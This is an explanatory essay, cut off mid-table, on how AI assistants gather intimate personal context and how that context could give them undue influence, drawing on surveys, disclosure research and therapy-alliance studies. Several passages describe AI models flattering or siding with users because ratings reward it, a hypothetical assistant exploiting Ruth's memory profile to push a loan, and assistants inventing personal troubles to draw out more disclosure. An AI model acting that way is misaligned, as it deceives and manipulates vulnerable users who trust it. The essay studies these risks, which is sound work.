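# Deep Personal Disclosure to AI Assistants and the Risk of Undue Influence

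## What an assistant knows about its user

Most people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to look things up or to get through their work. Many also tell them about illnesses, marriages, debts and fears, and the assistants increasingly keep a record of it. A doctor or an old friend who knows someone well can usually give them better advice than a stranger could, but can also steer them more easily, knowing what they are afraid of and whose approval they want. An assistant with intimate knowledge of a person could likewise use the same facts both to serve that person better and to gain undue influence over them.

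Here, an assistant "knows" a fact about its user if the fact is in the text from which it produces an answer, or if its software can fetch the fact and add it to that text.

### How a personal fact reaches an answer

Every assistant is built on a language model, a program that estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next in a text. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred words takes about four hundred rounds. To train the model, developers run it over an enormous body of books, websites and other writing, and adjust billions of internal numbers until its estimates come close to the words that actually followed. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, stresses that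 the output is "the product of statistics", however human it sounds.

A conversation does not change the model's internal numbers, though a company may later use it to train a new version. So for a personal fact to affect an answer, it nearly always has to be in the text the model processes while producing that answer. The limit on the length of that text is called the context window. The largest windows now hold a million tokens or more, roughly 750,000 English words, so most people's history would fit.

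Personal context means everything about a particular user that the model can read when it answers. It arrives by four routes.

An assistant's most obvious source of information about its user is the current conversation. With each new message, the software sends the model the whole exchange so far, or a shortened version if it has grown too long, so a remark from the morning is still available in the evening. The model can also infer things the user hasn't said. If someone asks about custody schedules and then about lawyers' fees, a divorce is likely, and the next answer may well assume one.

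Stored memories carry facts from one conversation into another. They are short notes, for example that the user is vegetarian or has two children, which the system saves either because the user asks it to or because it identifies the fact as useful. In later conversations, the system places these notes in the context window before the user's message, usually where the user can't see them. A note can remain even after the conversation it came from is deleted. Some systems also search old conversations for passages that resemble the new question and add those to the context window.

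A memory profile is a short summary of a user that the system writes from past conversations and includes in later ones. Unlike a saved note, it is an interpretation. A model condenses dozens of conversations into a few paragraphs, and a line such as "anxious about money, strained relationship with father" is the model's reading of what the user wrote. If that reading is wrong, the error carries over into every later conversation that includes the profile, including those about holidays or spreadsheets.

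Connected accounts are the fourth route. A user who links an email account, a calendar, a folder of files or a health app lets the assistant fetch material that the user never typed into the chat. Much of that material comes from other people, such as a sister's emails in the user's inbox.

The amount of information the main assistants keep without a specific request has grown quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from a list of saved notes to the user's past conversations. Google announced in August 2025 that Gemini would draw on past chats by default, and Anthropic began adding memory to Claude that September, starting with business customers. All three companies let users turn memory off or use a temporary mode that doesn't add to it. Defaults vary with the country, the subscription and the user's age, and companies revise them often, so a product's settings page is a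 better guide than any general statement. Turning memory off also does less than people may expect, because the assistant can still use the current conversation, which is often its most revealing source of information about the user.

### Training on ratings

How a model uses personal context depends largely on a later stage of training, called post-training. Before this stage, the model has only learned to continue text and makes a poor assistant. It might follow a question about panic attacks with three more questions about panic attacks, as might appear on a web forum. Companies use post-training to turn the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly.

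Post-training usually starts with sample conversations that show the kind of reply the company wants. Raters then compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. No company could hire enough people to judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, the preference model (often called a "reward model"). This model takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher the more the answer resembles those that raters chose.

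The usual way to tie the numbers to the choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will choose either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the preference model until these percentages fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The assistant's model then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Over many rounds, the assistant moves towards whatever raters tended to choose, including qualities that no rater was aware of rewarding.

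Companies use other signals too. Software can often check whether an answer in mathematics or code is right, and some developers have a model grade answers against written principles. But no program can check whether a woman should leave her husband, so on personal questions companies have to rely more on the judgment of raters, or of models used in their place.

A rater compares two answers a minute or so after reading them, before either has had any consequences. Suppose a man writes that his wife is being unreasonable and asks how to make her see it. One answer sympathises and drafts a message to her. The other asks how she would describe the same argument. If the second answer would spare him a separation, that benefit would appear months after the rating. The rater can see only warmth, fluency, effort, and whether the answer takes the man's side. Some products also collect a thumbs-up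 or thumbs-down from users, who rate just as early. If the man received the first answer, he would be rating one that had just agreed with him.

Ratings can reward flattery even if a company doesn't want it, but they don't necessarily do so. A careful rater can mark down an answer that grovels, and companies can instruct raters to do this. Still, it seems hard to dispute that a later benefit can raise an early rating only if the rater foresees it. A company could ask people weeks afterwards how the advice turned out, but such reports would be slow and sparse, and it would be difficult to trace an outcome to one answer among hundreds. Only experiments can settle how far early ratings make a model agree with people it has a lot of context on.

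### How many people confide

Conversations with chatbots are private, which makes them harder to study than social media posts, as Newsday pointed out in its coverage of recent surveys. Researchers mostly have to ask people what they do, and the answers depend heavily on the question.

The most reliable US figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 17 and 23 February 2026. Asked whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", 49% said yes. Of those users, 20% use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" (10% of all adults), 8% for companionship (4% of all adults) and 42% for medical advice (20% of all adults). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, based on the same survey, reports that adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional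 support or advice at twice the general rate.

The medical figure is the largest of the three, and it matters here because someone who asks a chatbot about a lump or a dose of medicine reveals intimate information, whether or not they would call it confiding. JCOTS combines the other two figures, reporting Pew's result as 14% of adults using chatbots for companionship or emotional support. That total is right only if nobody uses them for both. Pew's separate answers are consistent with any total from about 10% to about 14%.

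A second American survey has a much higher headline figure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". The polling firm YouGov ran the interviews in May 2026, and Washington Post staff helped write the questions. To count, a person had to use a language model and to have done at least one of seven things with it in the past six months. The seven include discussing feelings, asking for personal advice and seeking company when lonely, but also amusing oneself, which is the most common at 66% of the group. Someone who used a language model only for entertainment would therefore count as an AI companion user. Press accounts tend to omit this. For example, Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, a Korean news report on the Post's story, describes the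 27% as people who turn to chatbots with personal, emotional or social questions and leaves out entertainment.

Rainie and Husser (2026) published question-by-question results for the same survey, which make it possible to exclude uses such as limericks. Of the 1,000 people in the group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters and 32% had discussed their feelings. Because the group represents 27% of adult internet users, those shares equal about 10% and 9% of all adult internet users, almost exactly Pew's figures. The 20% who had turned to AI when lonely equal about 5%, compared with Pew's 4% for companionship. The match is partly luck, since Pew set no time limit and counted adults without internet access, while YouGov uses volunteers whom it matches to census data. Still, the two surveys roughly agree on comparable questions, even though their headline figures look far apart.

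The Elon survey is more useful for learning what people tell AI than for estimating how many do. In the same group, 39% tell AI things they would not tell other people. Rainie and Husser found that 41% had used it to explore questions about their finances and 31% to explore family matters. Respondents mostly did so on general-purpose assistants, with 54% naming ChatGPT as the chatbot they use most, 27% Gemini, and 1% Character.AI, a service built around fictional personalities. Few seem to confide in AI because they are sure of privacy. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 73% say they are open and honest with AI, but only 31% have a lot of or complete trust that the conversations stay private.

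The most informative study of who confides in AI comes from Israel. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Hadar Shoval, Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 584 adults who use generative AI and found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping. Among people in severe psychological distress, the share was 47.0%. The 29.3% is better compared with Pew's 20% of chatbot users than with its 10% of all adults, though the Israeli question was broader. A single such conversation was enough to count, according to *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026), a NEWSru.co.il news report on the study.

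Distress was the strongest predictor of using AI for support that Hadar Shoval and colleagues measured. People with an anxious attachment style, who worry about being abandoned, were also more likely to seek support from AI, but most of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for distress. People who avoid closeness were less likely to seek it, even when they were in need. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show whether distress came before or after the anxious attachment, and it did not measure whether the conversations helped. The results do suggest that assistants gather the most intimate personal context disproportionately from people in distress.

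Other estimates are higher. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, cites a preliminary survey in which about 24% of American adults had used language models for mental health support, along with figures of 37% for the United Kingdom and 28% for an Australian community sample. Estimates for the United States therefore range from one in ten to one in four, and the lower one comes from the better sample. Kim reports that a Korean recruitment site polled 1,110 young job seekers. Seventy percent had confided worries to generative AI, and 76% of those said they had acted on its advice. The poll is weak evidence about Koreans in general, but it indicates that some people make decisions based on these conversations.

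### The loan

In an invented case, a woman named Ruth starts using a general-purpose assistant in January, with memory switched on, to help with the paperwork for her divorce. Within a few weeks she is writing to it late at night about the marriage. In February she describes panic attacks, the worst after an argument in her lawyer's office. In March she writes about her father, who has told her since childhood that she is careless with money. In April an aunt dies and leaves her $60,000. A week later her brother asks to borrow all of it to keep his building firm open, and Ruth asks the assistant whether to lend it to him.

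By now the software adds a memory profile to her one-line question. The profile records that she is recently divorced, has panic attacks set off by conflict, has a critical father, doubts her own judgment about money, and has just inherited $60,000. Without the profile, a sensible assistant would ask whether she can afford to lose the sum and suggest a written agreement. With it, the assistant can point out that the divorce has left her housing unsettled and that she may need the money within the year, and can offer to help her word a refusal that is less likely to end in a fight.

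The assistant could use the same profile to tell Ruth instead that she has always been the generous one in the family and that lending the money would prove her father wrong. She might well rate that answer higher that night. The profile also has gaps that she cannot see. It contains only her side of every quarrel, and because it condenses four months of conversation, it leaves out a remark from February that her brother once borrowed $5,000 from her and repaid it in full.

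## Self-disclosure to machines and to people

Ruth told the assistant about her panic attacks. If she had linked her bank account, it could also have read her balance. From four months of messages, a model might infer that she finds it hard to refuse her family, which she has never told anyone. Any of these facts could shape the answer about the loan, but only telling the assistant about the panic attacks is self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal facts or feelings that it would not otherwise know. Reading the balance would be data collection, and the conclusion about her family would be an inference. People choose what to disclose, to whom, when and in what words, but they make no such choices about what is inferred.

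The psychologist Sidney Jourard began measuring self-disclosure in the 1950s with questionnaires that asked people how much they had told a parent, friend or spouse about matters such as money, work and their bodies. In 1973 Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor built the idea into social penetration theory, which describes how relationships develop as people disclose a wider range of topics (breadth) and more private ones (depth). People also tend to reciprocate, answering a confidence with one of about the same intimacy. Ruth's conversations had become much broader and deeper by April. It is less clear how reciprocity applies to them, because the assistant has no marriage or father of its own to tell her about.

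In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) divided disclosure into four levels of depth: public facts, preferences, personal meaning and emotional vulnerability. They tested whether earlier disclosures change a model's reply to a later message that reveals no more than before. A language model played 42 invented users, who talked to four assistant models in set sequences of these levels and then sent test messages matched in depth. Across 26 measures of behaviour, replies differed significantly depending on the earlier conversation in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%). The most frequent difference was in whether the model accepted the user's own account of things.

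In one pair of conversations, a user described concentrating on work and climbing. The model praised this as a smart way to manage energy when the earlier conversation had deepened gradually, but called it a "shield" against the user's real feelings when the user had been vulnerable throughout. The user had not said this in that message. After a run of deeper disclosure, 30 of 38 such differences were still detectable four shallow messages later, at a median of 58% of their original size. One simulated student who had mentioned panic attacks later needed to find the marking guide for a project, and the model warned that searching for it might start another attack.

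A single disclosure seems to matter less than a long series of them. Kwok and colleagues found differences in 20% of comparisons when they changed depth and duration together, but in very few when they changed only the deepest point of a conversation or only the order of the disclosures. The users were simulated and other models scored the replies, so the results don't show whether a real student would find the warning attentive or intrusive.

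### What disclosure does between people

Between people, disclosure and liking reinforce each other. In a 1994 meta-analysis of earlier studies, Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller found support for three effects. People like someone more when that person confides in them, they confide more in people they already like, and confiding in someone makes them like that person more. The last effect happens in the speaker, so in principle it could occur even with a listener that feels nothing. In 1997, Arthur Aron and colleagues had pairs of strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions for 45 minutes. These pairs ended up feeling closer than pairs who had made small talk.

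Disclosure may also benefit the speaker, whoever is listening. The largest body of experiments uses expressive writing, a method James Pennebaker introduced in the 1980s. Participants typically write for 15 to 20 minutes on each of three days about their deepest thoughts and feelings on something painful, while a control group writes about something dull, such as how they spent their time. *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) pooled 146 randomised studies and found an average effect of *r* = 0.075. If half of all participants improved, a correlation of that size would correspond to about 54% improving in the writing group and 46% in the control group. The benefit is small, but the writing takes only about an hour in total.

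Researchers disagree about whether expressive writing helps at all. In *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023) count three meta-analyses that found a benefit, including Frattaroli's, and three that found none. Frattaroli found better results when people wrote at least three times, for at least 15 minutes, in private and with specific instructions, but most studies meet those conditions, so they can't explain the disagreement. In their own trial with 833 students, Rude and colleagues found no significant difference in depression two weeks later between the standard expressive writing exercise and writing about time management. A version that encouraged people to accept painful emotions did better, but only among those who wrote longer essays.

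In these trials, expressive writing usually leaves people in a worse mood immediately afterwards, even in studies where it helps later. If a conversation with an assistant had the same effect, the user might rate it poorly at the time, and post-training on such ratings would steer the model away from similar conversations. Participants in the trials also write in confidence and get no reply, so the results concern putting distress into words and provide little evidence about confiding in something that answers and may change one's mind.

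People hold back a good deal even from their therapists. *Therapist Dishonesty and Its Association With Levels of Clinical Experience* (Jackson, Crumb and Farber, 2018) cites a survey in which 93% of therapy clients said they had lied or otherwise been dishonest with their therapist. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, that figure includes anyone who had lied about even one of 58 topics, and only 6% of the 547 clients surveyed had lied about more than 20. Still, the most common lie was a serious one, with 54% misleading their therapist about how bad they felt. Time reports that almost a third had lied about drugs and alcohol and 21% about their eating.

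Embarrassment explains only some of this. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a paper on the care of suicidal patients, cites a study of clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist. Seventy percent of them feared practical consequences, mainly being hospitalized against their will, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced. Clients might tell an AI assistant things they would hide from a therapist, because it cannot have them admitted. But a client who tells only the assistant has not told anyone who could help in person.

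### Why people may tell a machine more

People were confiding in machines long before language models. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was dismayed when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it. In 2018 Ho, Hancock and Miner found that disclosing to a chatbot could have emotional and relational effects similar to disclosing to a person.

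More recent evidence also suggests that judgment is a large part of the explanation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked about 1,900 people in three studies to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or with another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. On average, people expected more emotional support from the human but also more judgment, and the difference in expected judgment was larger. They expected the AI to be somewhat more confidential and the advice from both to be equally good.

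The human option was a stranger, which probably made the AI more appealing by comparison. In a separate study by Shi and colleagues, the question did not specify a stranger, and more people preferred a human for personal matters.

In two of the three studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people, regardless of their choice, to a five-minute text conversation with the AI or a human listener. Only participants who had wanted the AI rated it above the human, although its replies were equally empathetic to those who hadn't. Those who talked to a human found their listener far less judgmental than they had expected, by about one standard deviation. The listeners were strangers instructed to be supportive, so the result might not hold for relatives. Still, people seem to overestimate how harshly a listener will judge them, and someone who confides only in an assistant has no chance to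 find that out. Of those who talked to the AI, 70% would choose an AI for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human.

*Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) draws on the accounts of mothers who had moved their questions from Facebook groups to language models. Several mentioned hostile comments, and one pointed out that a group's administrators can see who wrote an "anonymous" post. These women wanted privacy from other mothers, which an assistant provides regardless of what data the company behind it keeps. That may be why so many people in the Elon survey were open with AI while doubting that their conversations would stay private.

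In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders, one participant got past feeling stupid by thinking "it doesn't matter — it's just AI". Another, whose father had been diagnosed with cancer, asked an AI every day how to stop worrying. Few friends could tolerate that question every day for months, and some people would be ashamed to keep asking them.

Assistants also respond to disclosure with more visible sympathy than people do. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models with the human supporters in a published collection of support conversations, and all eight models scored higher on empathy, validation and agreement. In one human conversation, a person anxious about failing a test moved on to the result, and the supporter simply asked what the score was. When another conversation had similarly returned to practical matters, GPT-4.1 kept offering reassurance.

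If "just AI" is part of the appeal, making an assistant seem more human could lead people to tell it less. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), an analysis of Japanese survey data, links deep disclosure to seeing AI as non-human while also finding a structural similarity in it. However, its measure of depth was weak, and people who disclose a lot may come to see AI that way as a result. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment that points the other way. Twenty-two adults talked to the same chatbot twice, once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant named Sam. They wrote more to Sam, even though most suspected that both were chatbots.

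The two effects may well coexist, since people could put more effort into writing to a person and still feel safer telling a machine something shameful. The questions in the experiment Dolan describes were about work, health and goals, where most people have little to be ashamed of, so effort would matter more there. This explanation can only be a guess because the experiment had 22 participants.

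### The closeness experiments

People might also disclose more if a model appears to confide in return. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), with 492 university students in Germany and a written version of Aron's questions. Each student answered eight questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small talk, while others got "deep talk", with questions about their most treasured memory or what they valued most in a friendship.

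The partners' answers had all been written in advance. Human volunteers wrote one set in a laboratory. PaLM 2, an older Google model, wrote the other after a one-sentence prompt to invent six students and answer as each of them. The software added short random waits so that a partner seemed to be typing. Afterwards the students rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping.

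In the first experiment, all 322 students believed that their partner was human. In the second, the researchers told another 170 students that they would be talking to an AI, gave them the deep-talk questions and compared them with the deep-talk groups from the first experiment. The table below shows average closeness on the nine-point scale. The figures in the last row are derived from the published averages.

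| Conversation and label | Human-written answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, "human" partner | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk, "human" partner | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk, "AI" partner | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

In deep talk, AI-written answers made students feel closer to their partner than human-written ones did, as long as the students believed a person had written them. The difference in small talk was not statistically significant. Telling students that their partner was an AI lowered closeness by nearly half a point on average and led them to write less, about 182 words in total rather than 198.

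The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a little stronger than the data allow. The AI's lead disappeared under the AI label, but the test of whether the label changed that lead was not significant (*p* = 0.155). A change at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the label had no effect. Students who were correctly told that an AI wrote the answers still felt about one point closer to it at the end than at the start.

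Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better because it disclosed more. They measured disclosure with a program that counts words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the humans' scored 32.3. Students felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher, and their own answers scored slightly higher when they read the AI's.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison uses answers from only twelve partners, six human and six invented, and a partner's score accounted for about 6% of the variation in closeness. The score is also based on a word count, so "I love my family and friends" would score very high despite revealing little. And the students' own scores did not significantly predict how close they felt, which fits poorly with the idea that they bonded by opening up.

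The design leaves out replies to what the user has said, which could well make a current assistant more effective. PaLM 2's answers were fixed before the students wrote anything. A current assistant replies to each message, and one with a memory profile can also bring up messages from last month.

### What a model discloses about itself

PaLM 2 made up the treasured memories in those answers, so they were not disclosures, which have to be about the speaker. The students took them for autobiography because the researchers had told them that the partner was real.

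Assistants now make many statements about themselves. Some are false on any view of machine minds, such as a model telling a grieving user that it lost its father too. Others, such as "Your story moved me", are harder to assess. Training can make a model likely to say this whether or not anything in it corresponds to being moved, so the sentence is poor evidence of a feeling, though it doesn't rule one out.

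An assistant can instead tell a user about how it works. For example, it might tell Ruth that it has a note about her divorce, or that it cannot see their conversation from March. She may not have known this, and she or the company could check it. If true, such a statement is the closest thing to self-disclosure that an assistant can reliably offer, and it would be more useful to her than a story about a father.

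Between people, a confidence also carries weight because it is risky. As Kleinert and colleagues point out, the listener may respond coldly or use the information against the speaker. A friend who tells Ruth about a debt gives Ruth some power over her, which is a reason for Ruth to trust the friend with a debt of her own. A model risks nothing when it makes up a debt, but the user may still answer in kind out of habit. In the deep-talk conversations, students disclosed more when their partner's answers disclosed more, though the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.18). A company that wanted more personal context from its users could try having the assistant volunteer invented troubles. Even therapists, whose troubles are real, are careful about how much they tell clients.

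### Disclosure and well-being on Character.AI

Researchers don't know whether confiding in a chatbot leaves people better or worse off. The most detailed study of habitual users, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service built around fictional personalities. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained more than 460,000 messages. The survey measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, mood and loneliness. It measured disclosure with seven questions about how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts and feelings with chatbots.

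About 12% of the study's participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and this group reported lower well-being than the others. More disclosure went with slightly higher well-being among the other participants (a coefficient of +0.08), but with lower well-being among the companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30).

That group contains only about 133 people, and the result depends on its definition. When Zhang and colleagues instead classified users by how they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot, 51% counted as companionship users, and disclosure no longer significantly changed the link between companionship and well-being.

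Of the shared conversations that the researchers classed as highly disclosing, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Participants chose which chats to share, so these percentages may not be typical even of Character.AI.

This pattern doesn't establish that confiding in a companion makes people unhappy, because the survey measured everything at one time. The same pattern would appear if unhappy people looked for company and had more painful things to tell. The Israeli survey makes that direction quite believable, since distress was the strongest predictor of turning to AI for support. Something else could also cause both the unhappiness and the confiding. A bereavement, for example, can lower someone's well-being, leave them living alone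 and give them a great deal to say. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but not for events like bereavement. They also recruited only current users with more than a month on the service, so the sample excludes people who confided in a chatbot for a few weeks, felt better and left, as well as people who left because it made things worse.

The expressive writing trials are stronger evidence about cause, because participants were randomly assigned to write about their feelings or not. On balance, they suggest that disclosure helps a little or makes no difference. They don't contradict the Character.AI results, since writing alone for three sessions is very different from spending a year of evenings talking to a character that always replies. A trial could connect the two by assigning people to disclose something painful to a chatbot, a private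 document or a human listener, and measuring their well-being some months later. It would also need to record whether they later told anyone else.

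## The working alliance and the influence it gives

People usually confide in a therapist because they want something to change, and for that the two have to agree on goals and on the tasks for reaching them. Clinicians call this agreement, together with the bond between helper and client, the working alliance. Psychotherapy researchers have studied it for decades and have more recently measured it in chatbot users. A client with a strong alliance is probably more willing to act on the helper's suggestions, which is beneficial only if the suggestions are sound.

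### Goals, tasks and bond

The idea of a working alliance comes from psychoanalysis. Freud wrote that his best results could vanish if something upset his personal relationship with a patient. Later analysts separated the patient's conscious cooperation from transference, the feelings a patient brings from earlier relationships. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) restated the idea to fit any kind of therapy and suggested that it also applied to teachers and students.

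If Ruth took her panic attacks to a therapist, she might want help getting her lawyer to stop upsetting her, while the therapist might prefer to work on how she reacts to conflict. Bordin expected such differences early in therapy, because many people are convinced that their difficulties come from outside. Ruth and the therapist would need to agree on a goal and on tasks, such as keeping a diary of arguments or rehearsing a difficult phone call, and Ruth would have to see how the diary related to her panic. According to Horvath and Marx, both must also accept responsibility for doing these tasks. The bond is the trust, acceptance and attachment between them, and the kind of bond depends on the work. A therapist who assigns a daily form builds a different kind of bond from one who talks about their own feelings, though not necessarily a weaker one.

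Most studies measure the alliance with a questionnaire, often a version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Clients rate statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on" (goals), "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct" (tasks) and "My therapist and I respect each other" (bond).

The alliance is narrower than liking, trust or attachment. Ruth could be very fond of a therapist who wasn't helping her. She could trust a pharmacist completely without working on anything with him. She could also stay attached to a therapist, turning to that person for safety and finding separation painful, long after the therapy had stopped helping. The difference is visible when an alliance deteriorates, which is called a rupture. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures* analysed the records of 221 clients at a training clinic and found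 that disagreements over goals and tasks were more likely than a weakening bond to lead to a rupture.

Agreement also doesn't mean that the therapist does whatever the client asks. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) reproduces part of a session with a man in treatment for anxiety. He tells the therapist that he trusts him, as the expert, to show him the best way to get over his worries. The therapist thanks him but says they first need a common understanding of the situation. The man then admits that he finds the diary they had planned as homework "damned silly stuff", and that he is afraid of looking honestly at the wilder person he was before he married. When the therapist asks whether his wife reads the diary, he says he had thought of discussing it with her but isn't sure he should. If the therapist had simply taken charge as the man asked,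 he might never have found out why the homework was going badly.

### Does a good alliance make people better?

Flückiger and colleagues combined results from 295 independent samples, covering more than 30,000 patients in studies published between 1978 and 2017. The average correlation between alliance and therapy outcome was *r* = 0.278, which means the two share about 8% of their variation (*r*²). The rest comes from everything else, including the severity of the illness and measurement error. If half of all patients improved, a correlation of this size would correspond to about 64% improving among those with stronger alliances and 36% among those with weaker ones.

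The result hardly varied between schools of therapy, and only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation. Therapy over the internet, by email, by video or by phone gave almost the same figure (*r* = 0.275, from 23 samples). The overall correlation is nearly four times the one Frattaroli found for expressive writing, but Frattaroli's came from randomised trials. The alliance studies could not randomise, because it would be unethical to assign patients to a bad relationship with their therapist.

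Without random assignment, the correlation could arise in several ways. A good alliance might help people recover. People who are already recovering might think better of their therapist. Or some patients might get on easily with everyone, including therapists, and also recover more easily. Flückiger and colleagues examined 66 studies that adjusted for factors such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they had improved early on, and found that the correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. That counts against the second and third explanations, but only as far as the original researchers had measured the right factors.

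A better method is to compare each patient with themselves over time. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, reanalysed data from 17 studies and 5,350 patients over the first seven sessions. When a patient rated the alliance higher than usual for them, their symptoms tended to be lower than usual at the start of the next session. Lower symptoms also predicted a better alliance. An easy temperament can't explain this because it doesn't change from week to week, but a good week at work might.

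Some studies disagree. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a review of earlier research, reports that the recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no effect of alliance on symptoms. It also describes three studies, two of them with overlapping samples, in which the whole effect was explained by how well patients carried out their exposure exercises, such as touching a door handle that feels contaminated and then not washing. On that evidence, the alliance helps partly because people will do frightening things for a therapist they work well with. Overall, alliance and improvement most likely strengthen each other, with the alliance having a modest effect of its own.

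### Counselling as influence

In 1968 the American psychologist Stanley Strong drew on laboratory research on persuasion to describe counselling as a process of interpersonal influence. When a counsellor contradicts a client's view, the client feels the discomfort of inconsistency, known as cognitive dissonance. The client can relieve it by changing their mind, deciding that the counsellor isn't credible, persuading the counsellor to agree, finding someone else who agrees, or concluding that the matter isn't important.

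Strong reasoned that clients find it harder to dismiss a counsellor whom they see as expert, attractive and trustworthy, and so are more likely to change. By "attractive" he meant likeable and similar to the client. He therefore described counselling as having two stages, in which the counsellor first builds these perceptions and the client's involvement, and then uses the resulting influence to bring about change.

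Clients seem to see counsellors roughly in terms of Strong's three qualities. In *Multidimensional perception of counselor behavior*, 202 people watched films of three famous therapists and rated each on 36 scales. The ratings grouped into the three qualities for Carl Rogers and Fritz Perls, but into only two for Albert Ellis. The study did not test whether these perceptions changed anyone's mind.

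Strong's account applies equally when the counsellor is wrong. If Ruth has come to see the assistant as knowledgeable, warm and on her side, she will find its advice about the loan harder to dismiss than a stranger's, whether that advice is good or bad.

Bordin distinguished his approach from Strong's. Some researchers in Strong's tradition had tried to change clients' expectations by, for example, giving the therapist artificial status. Bordin instead emphasized reaching agreement, with both sides being open about their hopes and hidden agendas. This gives clients some protection that merely being impressed by the helper does not, because they can notice when the helper's suggestions stop serving the goal they agreed to.

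Feeling understood may in itself make people easier to influence. Yirmiya and Fonagy, in *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025), argue that therapy works mainly by building epistemic trust, a willingness to accept what another person tells us as reliable and relevant. People are normally wary of revising their view of the world on someone else's word. They become less wary when they feel that the other person has understood their story, because this suggests that the person cares about their welfare. The theory has only preliminary support from studies of therapy sessions. If it is right, though, an assistant with a memory profile could make a user less wary just by mentioning the right details.

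Between people, feeling understood is a fairly good reason for trust, because understanding someone takes time and attention that could have gone elsewhere. A therapist who remembers the name of a client's aunt has probably made an effort. An assistant needs only a few tokens in its context window to recall the name, so using it in an answer is almost no evidence of whose interests the answer serves. Yirmiya and Fonagy warn that artificial understanding could make some people too credulous, and they worry most about those with complex trauma or difficulties in relationships.

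### Alliance scores for chatbots

The first large studies of alliance with chatbots were of Woebot and Wysa, two apps based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In 2021, researchers linked to Woebot's maker reported that within five days users formed bonds comparable to those in studies of human therapy. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) found much the same for Wysa in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. They replaced "therapist" with "Wysa" in the questionnaire and gave it to 1,205 new users with signs of anxiety or depression. The table below shows two of the four statements for each part of the alliance, scored from 1 to 5. The averages for goals and tasks come from the published scores for individual statements.

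| Part (average of four statements) | Statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bond (3.98) | "Wysa and I respect each other" | 4.40 |
| | "I believe Wysa likes me" | 3.72 |
| Goals (3.62) | "Wysa and I agree on what is important for me to work on" | 3.83 |
| | "Wysa and I collaborate on setting goals for this program" | 3.38 |
| Tasks (3.33) | "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct" | 3.56 |
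| | The sessions have made it clearer how I might change | 2.92 |

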